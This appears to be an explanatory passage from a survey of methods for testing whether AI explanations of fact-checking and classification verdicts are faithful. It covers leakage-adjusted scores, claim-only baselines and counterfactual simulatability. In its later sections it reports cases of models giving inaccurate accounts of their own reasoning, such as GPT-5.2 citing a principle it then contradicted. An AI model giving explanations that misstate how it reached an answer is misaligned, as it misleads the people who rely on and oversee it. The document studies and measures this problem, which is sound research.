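In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the work with more datasets, more kinds of explanation and four other simulators. They chose the texts so that the classifier had labelled half of them correctly and half incorrectly. A simulator that always gave the correct class would therefore score 0.5. Yet simulators that received only the task description and the class names, with no information about the classifier, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Such a score requires matching at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, because

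0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The simulators and the classifier may have misjudged the same ambiguous texts, or some of the labels treated as correct may have been wrong. In either case, a high score was possible without an explanation.

Adding explanations usually changed few answers. The gains were small with three of the four simulators, while Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern. On film reviews, the simulators almost always gave the correct label, whatever else was in the prompt. For a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as signs that somebody is not a dentist. The first description is more helpful, but both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate another classifier didn't solve the problem and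 generally lowered scores.

Explanations helped the simulator most on hard tasks, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance. Poché and colleagues say that their results are consistent with simulators taking a shortcut but do not establish that simulators make no use of the explanations.

Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately empty explanation, in which the only concept for each class was the class's own name. When the names were hidden, this explanation gave the simulator no information about the classifier except that "Class_0" meant "surgeon", yet it scored higher than every real explanation method. An explanation could therefore score well by leaking the labels, and banning the names wouldn't prevent this, since a synonym or a typical word would also reveal the class.

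The simulators in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so the results may not hold for larger models. They could change in either direction, because a stronger model can follow an explanation more closely but can also solve more tasks without one. When Wang and colleagues used models as readers, GPT-4o's accuracy didn't depend on the explanation, but the smaller Mistral's did.

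The PHEME test is less exposed to this problem in one respect, because its reader, GPT-3.5, was given the explanation and asked what it showed, with "irrelevant" as a possible answer. It gave that answer for about two-thirds of the single important replies, so the text clearly had some effect on its answers. But GPT-3.5 was also given the claim, and the prompt did not tell it to disregard its prior knowledge.

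Poché and colleagues recommend the following for tests with machine readers:

- Include many cases in which the explained model is wrong, because these separate imitation of the model from simply knowing the answer.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the label, and distrust any test in which it wins.
- Use several readers, report their results separately and give preference to the more capable ones.
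- Repeat the test with enough different samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the reader can't easily solve alone.

PHEME already meets the first of these, since its verifier is often wrong. For the second, an evaluator could add the sentence "This claim is false" or "This claim is true" to match the verifier's prediction. A reader would probably rate that sentence both informative and faithful nearly every time.

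### Changing the prompt or the model

A machine reader's performance also depends on the prompt. *XAI-Arena* (2026), which uses language models to grade explanations, cites earlier studies in which the models' performance varied with the prompt's phrasing and the model chosen. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), models' accuracy on claims changed with the position of the relevant evidence in the prompt and fell when prompts were longer. A machine reader may therefore miss the decisive sentence in a long summary when it would have noticed it in a short reply.

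Rankings tend to be more stable than scores. When Poché and colleagues reorganised their prompt in 2026, scores rose significantly for eight of ten prompt types, but the old and new results still correlated at 0.87. In *ConSim*, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini all ranked the same explanation method first. The judges in the legal reasoning study also gave different absolute scores but similar rankings.

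This is a good reason to trust the claim that summaries beat single replies more than the claim that 77 per cent of summaries are informative. However, it doesn't validate a ranking, because several readers can share a weakness. *ConSim* states in its limitations section that there is no proof people would rank the methods in the same order. Bilal and colleagues' published comparison of models uses only one prompt, and they acknowledge that the effects of prompt design and of substituting open-source models are unclear.

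### When the reader knows how the story ended

PHEME's rumours come from some of the most heavily reported events of 2014 and 2015. A model trained on news archives may have learned that the Germanwings co-pilot crashed the plane deliberately, or that a soldier died in Ottawa. If its label comes from that training rather than from the explanation, a poor explanation can appear to have conveyed the label.

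Language models can judge many claims this way. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT correctly fact-checked 72 per cent of 12,000 political claims from PolitiFact. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) reports that models were worse at recognising misinformation when they did not already know the underlying fact. Larger models did better overall, but their performance depended more on that knowledge.

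Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to separate memory from reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open language model, 2,554 claims without any evidence and asked whether each was true. Then they replaced dates and the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders and asked again.

| Qwen3-14B's answers, without evidence | Original claim | Names hidden |
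|---|---|---|
| True claims it called true | 42% | 13% |
| False claims it called false | 85% | 94% |
| All claims it judged correctly | 71% | 68% |

The bottom row barely changes because 68 per cent of the claims were false, so a model that answers "false" more often still does well. The top row shows the change. The model rated the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as certainly true, then as certainly false once his name, the country and the date were hidden.

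To check whether hiding names had made the claims harder, Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, which was trained on text collected before 2018 that could not have included how most of the stories ended. It labelled more of the true claims correctly when names were hidden, and they conclude that most of Qwen's drop comes from memorised outcomes. But GPT-2-XL is a weak control. It judged only 61 per cent of the original claims correctly, less than it would have by answering "false" every time, so its performance had little room to fall. Hiding names also makes some claims impossible to verify, such as the claim that an unnamed rapper is running for president of an unnamed country. Some of Qwen's drop may therefore come from losing the use of background knowledge rather than memorised outcomes. The distinction hardly matters for evaluating explanations, since in both cases the verdict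 comes from somewhere other than the explanation.

In another test by Lu and Setiawan, Qwen judged 75.3 per cent of claims correctly with no evidence and 84.4 per cent with all the available evidence. The second figure alone would overstate how useful the evidence was, because Qwen could reach most of that accuracy without it. Telling Qwen to use only the evidence increased the effect of changing that evidence, so instructions can somewhat reduce a model's reliance on memory.

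None of these experiments asked a model what an explanation signals, which is a different question from whether a claim is true. The Ottawa example suggests that GPT-3.5 did not answer from memory alone, because it gave four different answers to six explanations of the same claim. But it answered "true" for the reply that merely repeated the claim, as one would expect if it was relying on memory of the soldier's death. It could also have treated repetition as confirmation. Showing GPT-3.5 the claim without an explanation would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but Bilal and colleagues don't report doing so.

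The human annotators could also have used outside knowledge, since they were judging famous events years later. If they and a model both use outside knowledge of an outcome, they will agree on the label, and this will look like evidence that the model interprets explanations well.

Using fresh rumours would only partly help. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims from articles published after six models' training data ended and found that the models could still settle some of them. Some of the claims restated old facts, and others followed from combining several older facts. For example, when a rumour spreads that a politician has just admitted to a decade-old scandal, most of what a reader needs to judge it has been public for years.

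## How much of the score comes from the claim itself or from restating the verdict?

A system whose explanations only stated the verdict, as in "This claim is false", would outscore every method in the PHEME study on both informativeness and label agreement without giving a reason for any verdict.

A reader may also guess the verdict from the claim alone. If the rumour were that aliens had closed the Marlow Street bridge, most people asked for a label would choose "false" even after reading an explanation about the traffic, so their correct answer would not show that the explanation was good.

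### What the claim gives away

The claim-only baseline is the answer the reader gives when it sees the claim without an explanation. Researchers have tested verifiers in a similar way, by training a classifier on claims and labels without the evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that such classifiers were competitive on FEVER with the best models that used evidence.

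FEVER is an extreme case. The table compares it with two later datasets, using figures from the papers that introduced them, *FEVEROUS* (2021) and *AmbiFC* (2021). FEVEROUS has evidence in tables as well as text, and AmbiFC's claims are rewritten questions.

| Dataset | Accuracy from the claim alone | Accuracy of always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | about 62% | 33% |
| FEVEROUS | 58% | 56% |
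| AmbiFC, two labels | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| AmbiFC, three labels | 62.2% | 60.5% |

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) notes that the wording of FEVER's claims helps to predict their labels, and attributes this to the artificial way annotators produced the claims. In LIAR and MultiFC, two datasets of real claims, the wording also helps to predict the label, but there the pattern reflects political viewpoints.

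How well a verdict can be predicted from the claim alone varies even between fact-checking websites. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022), a classifier that saw only the claim beat one that saw only the evidence on Snopes claims, as long as the evidence did not leak the verdict. On PolitiFact claims, the claim-only classifier did much worse than the evidence-only one. Models' knowledge of the claims varies too. GPT-4o performed poorly without evidence on the two sets of PolitiFact claims in *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (2025), whereas ChatGPT had correctly judged most claims in a much larger PolitiFact collection. An evaluator therefore has to measure the claim-only baseline for the specific reader and claims used in the evaluation.

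These classifiers predicted the true label, whereas label agreement depends on the verifier's prediction. But a verifier can learn the same shortcuts. If it labels claims "false" because of their wording, a reader who notices the wording will agree with the verifier, whatever the explanation contains. A faithful explanation would have to show that the evidence hardly affected the verdict.

### Adjusting for guesses and leaks

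Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, to deal with both problems. The reader tries to predict a model's output under three conditions. It sees the model's input *x* with the explanation *e*, the input alone, or the explanation alone. Write "correct" as 1 when the reader's prediction matches the model's output and 0 when it doesn't. The gain from one explanation is then

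gain = correct(*x*, *e*) − correct(*x*),

which is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. An explanation counts as leaking if correct(*e*) = 1, meaning that the reader can recover the output without seeing the input. LAS is the average of the two groups' average gains:

LAS = ½ × (average gain of leaking explanations + average gain of non-leaking explanations).

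Suppose a system produces 100 explanations, of which 80 leak.

| Group | Explanations | Correct from input alone | Correct with explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 78 | +22.5 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 11 | 9 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 71 | 87 | +16 points |

The raw gain is 16 points, but LAS is (22.5 − 10) / 2, or 6.25. Explanations that leak the verdict produce an average gain of 22.5 points, and the rest produce an average loss of 10. LAS is lower than the raw gain because it weights the two groups equally, even though most of the explanations leak.

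Weighting the two groups equally makes LAS sensitive to individual answers in the smaller group. In this example, each non-leaking explanation counts four times as much as a leaking one, so one more correct answer in the non-leaking group would raise LAS from 6.25 to 8.75.

LAS also doesn't remove the benefit of leaking. If the system replaced its 80 leaking explanations with bare statements of the answer, the reader would get all 80 right. The gain in that group would rise to 25 points and LAS to 7.5, even though the explanations would be worse. If the system did the same with the other 20, the non-leaking group would be empty and LAS would be undefined.

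### High accuracy, low adjusted scores

Hase and colleagues used T5, a language model, as the reader. They trained it on the outputs of the model being explained, and sometimes hid the input or the explanation so that it would learn to use each alone. The tasks were CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

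One study compared human explanations with those from four systems. Two of the systems generate an explanation from the input alone, while the other two are also given the answer to justify.

| Explanations | SNLI: reader's accuracy | SNLI: LAS | CommonsenseQA: reader's accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 98.36% | 4.31 | 90.11% | 14.73 |
| One model for both jobs, answer not given | 93.72% | −15.83 | 81.05% | −7.07 |
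| One model for both jobs, answer given | 99.97% | 4.34 | 92.31% | −1.31 |
| Separate models, answer not given | 93.87% | 0.55 | 82.21% | 3.76 |
| Separate models, answer given | 99.84% | 6.74 | 88.53% | 10.32 |

The reader's accuracy alone would be a poor guide. On SNLI, the reader was right 99.97 per cent of the time with one system's explanations, but their LAS was only 4.34, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 4.12. With another system's explanations, the reader was right 93.72 per cent of the time, but their LAS was −15.83 because those that didn't leak tended to mislead the reader. On CommonsenseQA, the explanations that gave the highest accuracy, 92.31 per cent, had a slightly negative LAS.

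The exact scores depend heavily on the random seed and the reader model. When Hase and colleagues retrained the models with two other seeds, the score of −15.83 became −5.55 and −4.66. With RoBERTa as the reader instead of T5, the LAS of human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09. Judged by T5, human explanations leaked the label about 97 per cent of the time on SNLI and 85 per cent on CommonsenseQA, so about 3 per cent of the explanations on SNLI determined half of the human score.

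### What people thought of the explanations

Three of the researchers took T5's place for 600 examples and gave 1,800 answers, one for each combination of input and explanation. Their judgements of leakage had a rank correlation of 0.53 with T5's, and their gains had a rank correlation of 0.29 with T5's gains. In most disagreements about leakage, the researchers could recover the answer from the explanation alone and T5 couldn't. This happened with 87 of the 214 explanations from which T5 couldn't recover the answer. By human standards, then, T5 put many explanations in the wrong group, the one that LAS weights most heavily.

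Hase and colleagues also collected 902 ratings from crowd workers, who judged on a five-point scale how well each explanation supported the answer. The ratings didn't correlate well with LAS. The best predictor of a rating was whether T5 could recover the answer from the explanation alone, even though the instructions told workers to give low ratings to explanations that merely repeated the answer. The workers may have rewarded restatement anyway, or strong reasons may make the answer obvious. Either way, human ratings are not a dependable way to screen out leakage.

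### Correct answers and missing context

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, used a simpler score:

rationale quality = accuracy(input and explanation) − accuracy(input).

Accuracy here is measured against the correct answer, not the model's prediction, so a gain in fact-checking would mean more correct verdicts. Human explanations raised accuracy by 7.77 points on SNLI and 21.26 on CommonsenseQA. Explanations from a model that generated its answer and explanation together lowered it by 0.86 and 6.21 points.

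Wiegreffe and colleagues also trained models to predict the answer from the explanation alone. With human explanations for CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 84.84 per cent without the question and 90.42 per cent with it. The gap was wider on a later version of the dataset, with 68.63 per cent without the question and 80.84 per cent with it. For a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the explanation is that this usually indicates a good time. This supplies a missing step but makes little sense without the question.

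The same explanation can support different verdicts for different claims. "The gas company has found no leak" supports "false" if the claim is that a leak closed the bridge, and "true" if the claim is that the air there is safe. A reader who sees only this sentence can't tell which verdict it supports. A low score when the claim is withheld is therefore not evidence that the explanation is bad.

Two other tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues examine whether a model's answers and explanations depend on each other. One adds increasing noise to the input and checks whether both outputs break down at about the same noise level. The other removes the words that mattered most to the answer and checks whether this harms the explanation more than removing random words does. It then removes the words that mattered most to the explanation and checks the answer in the same way. Their models did well on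 both tests, but they describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

A gain in predicting the model's answers isn't sufficient either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a model's answer to one question about a passage and asked it to predict the model's answer to another. Adding Llama's step-by-step reasoning on the original question raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting other models' answers. About three-quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage that helps predict any of the models' answers.

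### Measuring new information

Accuracy changes only when the reader's answer changes. Suppose a reader sees only the claim and gives "false" a probability of 0.40 and the other two labels 0.30 each. An explanation then raises the probability of "false" to 0.80. The reader answers "false" both times, so the gain in accuracy is zero, although the explanation has made the reader much more confident.

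Conditional V-information captures such changes. V is a family of models, for example every version of T5 that training could produce. The V-entropy of a label *Y*, given some text *B*, is the uncertainty that remains for the best model in the family:

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) = lowest achievable average of −log *f*(*y* | *b*), over all models *f* in V.

The information that an explanation *R* adds is the reduction in this uncertainty:

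*I*ᵥ(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *R*).

In the example, the explanation adds log 0.80 − log 0.40, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Restricting the calculation to a family of models matters because an encrypted explanation in principle contains as much information as the original but is useless to a reader who can't decode it.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, used this idea to score only what an explanation adds to a restatement. They combine the question and answer into a statement *b* with no reasons in it, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train one evaluator on such statements alone and another on the statements with explanations:

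REV = log *g*(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log *g*′(*y* | *b*).

A positive score means the explanation makes the answer more probable than the statement does. A score near zero means the explanation adds nothing, and a negative score means it fails to support the answer.

On ECQA, a set of explanations for CommonsenseQA, statements with no reasons scored high on LAS and rationale quality but low on REV. Human explanations had a REV score of 0.79, and explanations generated for the correct answer scored 0.78. When a system had to produce both the answer and the explanation, its explanations scored 0.58 if the answer came first and 0.56 if the explanation came first. People who judged 230 of the examples ranked the four kinds of explanation in the same order as REV, while LAS and rationale quality reversed the last two.

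REV does not measure whether the answer is right. GPT-3 answered 77 per cent of CommonsenseQA questions correctly and LaMDA, another language model, 59 per cent, but their explanations had similar average REV scores of 0.92 and 0.99. Both models usually gave new information supporting whatever they had answered. Chen and colleagues also note that REV does not measure whether an explanation is factual, and that it depends on the quality of the human explanations used for training.

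### Removing the leaked words

In *RORA* (2024), Jiang, Lu and colleagues object that a statement combining the question and answer may reveal the answer completely. If the evaluator gives the answer a probability of 0.99 after reading the statement, no explanation can add more than 0.01 to that probability. This is a particular worry for fact-checking because a veracity label is one of a few fixed words, and the natural restatement, "This claim is false", contains the label.

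RORA instead compares the explanation with the question alone, but tries to exclude the part of the explanation that leaks the answer, *R*ʟ:

RORA = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*, *R* without *R*ʟ).

Simply deleting the leaked words doesn't work well, so the method has three steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Integrated Gradients, the method that Bilal and colleagues used to score posts, then identifies the words it relies on. Jiang and colleagues want a small model because it is more likely to learn obvious giveaways than to follow an argument.
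2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. An explanation ending in "the answer is true" might gain a copy ending in "the answer is false", with the facts unchanged.
3. The evaluator trains on all the copies, with a penalty for relying on features whose relationship to the correct answer changes between them. The facts still help it to predict the answer, but the giveaways no longer do.

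Jiang and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA, whose questions have true-or-false answers. For a question about Chuck Norris riding a horse, the human explanation lists the facts that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses.

| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS | Rationale quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts written by people | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| The same facts, plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
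| Question and answer as a statement | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

Only RORA scores the facts well above both kinds of restatement and hardly changes when the answer is added to them. Without the three-step correction, the answer alone scored 0.673, close to the 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) that is the most a reader can gain when it starts with an even guess. The problem extends beyond true-or-false questions. On ECQA, LAS gave the bare answer 0.506 and the human explanation 0.365.

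RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges, with GPT-4's first. For individual explanations, its correlation with the judges' scores was a modest 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. This comparison favors RORA because the judges rated how much each explanation added beyond the question and answer. The correction also has settings to choose, and when Jiang and colleagues made the penalty very large, the evaluator unlearned useful features too and scores fell towards zero.

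### The same sentence as best and worst

*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) uses the bare label in the opposite way, as the explanation that a good measure should score highest. It tests measures of consistency between explanations and labels, and nothing is more consistent with a label than the label itself. A good measure's scores should also change when an explanation's meaning changes but not when only the wording does, and the bare label should score about the same whether or not the model being explained is accurate.

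None of the existing measures tested met all three conditions. On SNLI, adding the bare label improved a pretrained reader's predictions by only 9.10 points, because the reader could already predict most answers from the input. For a reader without pretraining, the improvement was 54.77 points. On CommonsenseQA the difference was smaller, with gains of 18.60 points for the pretrained reader and 23.83 for the other. Both readers received the same text in each comparison, so the size of a gain partly reflects how much the reader could still improve, and some evaluators therefore divide the gain by that amount.

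Chan and colleagues found a similar effect with people. To stop five annotators from using what they already knew, they shifted every letter in 50 questions by one place, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The annotators had to learn from examples how the coded questions and answers were related. The bare label improved their predictions by 71.6 points with the coded text, compared with 51.6 with the original text.

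FRAME and RORA are compatible because they test different things. The bare label should score highest on a test of whether an explanation conveys the verdict, and close to zero on a test of whether it gives reasons. Chan and colleagues similarly write that the label provides very limited information about anyone's reasoning, so consistency with it cannot be enough to establish that an explanation is faithful or plausible.

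### Good explanations usually reveal the verdict

Penalising every explanation that leaks would be a mistake. Hase and colleagues say that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, and the human explanations in their study leaked most of the time. "The gas company has found no leak, and users can see a film crew on the bridge" gives away the verdict on the gas-leak rumour because the reasons are strong. A system that avoided leaking would have to make its reasons vaguer or leave out the most important one. Stating the verdict is also fine, because people who read a fact-check want to know it.

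To find how much of the score comes from restating the verdict, an evaluator can compare the score of the bare verdict with that of the explanation after its verdict is removed. If a reader still infers "false" after the evaluator deletes "so this claim is false", the remaining text supports the verdict by itself. LIAR-PLUS similarly contains PolitiFact's summaries without the sentences that include the label. Removing the verdict this way works when it has its own sentence, but is harder when a single word, such as "hoax" or "debunked", both states the verdict and describes the evidence.

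### What the PHEME study would need

Bilal and colleagues don't report a claim-only baseline or a restatement control. The closest substitute for a claim-only baseline is their "most similar reply", which often just repeats the claim, though some of these replies contain a reaction or new information. When this reply was informative, it agreed with the verifier nearly as often as the best summary did, which is uncomfortably close.

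GPT-3.5 is instructed to treat users' denials as a sign that a claim is "false". A summary that says "the majority deny this" therefore almost repeats the instructions' description of the "false" label, and in that respect restates the label.

But the sentence also describes the thread, which is all the evidence the verifier has. The verifier also receives information about which posts deny the rumour. If most users do deny it, and the verifier predicted "false" for that reason, the sentence is accurate and faithful. If the summariser misjudged the majority, or the verifier relied on something else, the sentence conveys a label without a genuine reason. RORA might well treat "deny" as a leaked word in both cases, because it identifies words that predict the label across the whole dataset.

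Deleting the majority opinion from the summaries would show how much of the score depends on it. In the Ottawa example, the summary of the top 50 per cent of posts would still mention users asking for confirmation, so a reader could reasonably answer "unverified". The summary of the top 25 per cent would contain only part of the original claim, which wouldn't support the answer "false".

Four runs of the reader would separate these effects across the dataset.

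| Run | What the reader sees | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | The claim | What the reader already knows or can guess |
| Explanation only | The explanation | Whether the text reveals the label without the claim |
| Both | The claim and the explanation | The usual score |
| Bare restatement | The claim and a sentence naming the verifier's label | The score available without any reasons |

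PHEME's reader can answer "irrelevant", and a reader that follows the instructions should always do so in the claim-only run, where there is no explanation. The baseline would then be zero, and subtracting it would change nothing. The evaluator should therefore also make the reader guess the verifier's label without that option, once with the explanation and once without it, and compare the results thread by thread. A gain of 5 points could mean that the explanation corrected 5 guesses in a hundred, or that it corrected 30 and made 25 right ones wrong.

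For the restatement run, an evaluator could use "This claim is false" for some threads and "Most users deny this claim" for others, with matching sentences for the other labels. If the second wording scores as high as the first, the reader treats a report of opinion as a verdict. A summary could then score high with only one sentence about the majority opinion. This run would also serve as the leakage control that Poché and colleagues recommend.

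The extra work would be moderate. The claim-only and restatement runs don't depend on how a system generates its explanations, so all ten methods could share them. In the original four-answer format, the three missing runs would mean asking the reader 14,796 more questions, compared with the 12,330 that produced the published scores.

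## What would a stricter test of faithfulness measure?

In a stricter test, the reader predicts the verifier's verdict on a changed version of the thread, whereas the tests so far use the same thread that the explanation describes. Suppose again that the verifier labelled the Marlow Street bridge rumour "false" only because a new account had posted it, but the explanation cites the gas company and the film crew. If the replies about them were removed, a reader who believed the explanation would expect a different verdict. The verifier would still label the rumour "false", and the reader's wrong prediction would count against the explanation.

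Researchers call a changed version of an input a counterfactual. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation helps a reader predict the model's output on such inputs.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to free-text explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* They objected to testing readers on the case explained because the explanation may already contain the answer, and because people shouldn't have to read a new explanation for every input to understand how a model behaves. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Penguins can't fly, but the reader is predicting the model's answer, and a model that really used its stated rule would give that one.

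GPT-4 failed a test of this kind. When asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, it answered yes, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, GPT-4 answered no. The explanation was coherent and supported the original answer, so it would have passed a test of label agreement.

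To measure this, Chen and colleagues had language models write ten yes-or-no follow-up questions for each explanation on StrategyQA. Crowd workers then judged which answer the explanation implied, if any. Roughly four in ten of the questions had no implied answer and were left out of the score:

precision = (implied answers that match the model's actual answers) / (questions with an implied answer).

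A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions that remain. An explanation that settles only near-copies of the original question has low generality, even if its precision is perfect.

Precision on StrategyQA was between 77 and 84 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because different people's ratings correlated with one another at about 0.39.

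As a check, Chen and colleagues made the models defend the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. That is reassuring, but checking label agreement would also have caught these explanations, because they point to the wrong answer. More importantly, nobody predicted the answers without an explanation, so some of the 80 per cent may come from the original question and answer, which the workers could also see.

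### How much the explanation adds

Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues supplied the missing comparison in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Their reader sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the model's new answer once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

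If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.30. This means the explanation removed a net 30 per cent of the reader's errors. A score of 1 means the reader predicted perfectly with the explanation, and a negative score means the explanation made the reader less accurate. NSG becomes unstable when the reader is already nearly perfect. With a starting accuracy of 0.95, one more correct answer in a hundred raises NSG by 0.20.

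This design also accounts for explanations that only restate the verdict. The reader knows the original answer in both conditions, so "this claim is false" tells them nothing new.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, served as readers. The questions came from seven datasets and included whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave and whom a self-driving car should spare. The changed question was usually another real record that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids the odd inputs that artificial edits can produce, such as a patient with medically inconsistent symptoms.

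Every model's explanations made readers' predictions more accurate on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. But about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, which contradicted that principle.

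Part of the remaining error comes from the model rather than its explanations, because a model that doesn't always answer the same question the same way can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would have had an NSG of 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for its explanations.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they reach their answers. The drop is consistent but small. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models' explanations. Other models' explanations therefore achieved 88 per cent of the original score in that family, and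 a higher share in the other four.

The outsider may have described the model's criteria correctly, since models trained on similar text may weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. But it had no access to the model's reasoning, so a high NSG alone doesn't show that an explanation contains information from inside the model. The difference between the two scores is better evidence that it does.

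The positive results may also depend on the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) covers explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. For two Qwen models, explanations from the original versions gave no improvement across five readers, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from versions with further training helped the weak readers but misled the strong ones, because their confident, specific predictions were often wrong. A rumour thread partly resembles both kinds of task, since the verifier chooses from a few labels but reads messy conversation.

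### The choice of questions and readers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, kept the explanations fixed and used seven kinds of follow-up questions. Some came from language models without further constraints, while others followed a rule, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds" or adding a relevant fact to the question. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 0.30 when the reader was GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.15 when it was the stronger GPT-4.1. These are plain differences in accuracy, so they aren't comparable with NSG.

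The kind of question mattered at least as much. With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 23 points on questions with a changed quantity word, but by only one point on questions with an added fact, which it already answered correctly 82 per cent of the time without an explanation. A researcher who used only one kind of question could have concluded that the explanations were very helpful or nearly useless, depending on which kind they chose.

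The 23-point gain depends partly on scoring, because Hong and Roth counted it as a wrong answer when a reader declined to guess. GPT-4.1 answered 39 per cent of the questions with a changed quantity word without an explanation and 66 per cent with one. Its accuracy on the questions it answered hardly changed, from 84 to 85 per cent. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have been about 63 per cent without explanations and 73 per cent with them, a gain of 10 points.

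The 28 people in the same study had to answer every time. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent over 700 questions, which could easily be chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. An evaluator should therefore require a forecast for every case, because otherwise an explanation can score well by making the reader more willing to answer.

### Checking whether the explanation mentions the change

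Another kind of test needs no forecast. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted words into a model's input until its prediction changed, then checked whether its new explanation mentioned them. In one example, the model judged that a description of a musician in a black suit neither implied nor contradicted "a tall person in a suit". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", but the explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention "blue".

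Atanasova and colleagues found at least one such insertion for 31 to 59 per cent of test cases, depending on the model and dataset. This isn't the share of all explanations that are unfaithful, because one failure among up to 32 insertions (16 from a trained editing model and 16 random) was enough to count a test case. A longer search would probably have found more. The researchers also acknowledge that an inserted word may make the model focus on something else in the input, in which case an explanation that omits the word could still be faithful.

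Their other test turns the reasons in an explanation into a new input. If those reasons were enough for the original prediction, the model should make the same prediction from them alone. On a dataset about common sense, the prediction changed in 23 to 40 per cent of cases. The equivalent for rumours would be to run the verifier on only the replies that the explanation relies on.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that tests like these measure only self-consistency, because the tests compare a model's outputs with one another and never examine the process that produced them. A model could use one internal process to choose an answer and another to write a matching explanation, and still pass. The researchers regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. When they ran several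 of these tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave widely different results. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, also found that faithfulness measures can disagree substantially about which explanations to select.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and, separately, to the explanation. The score is high when the two sets of contributions are similar. They don't claim this measures faithfulness either, though it comes closer to the model's workings.

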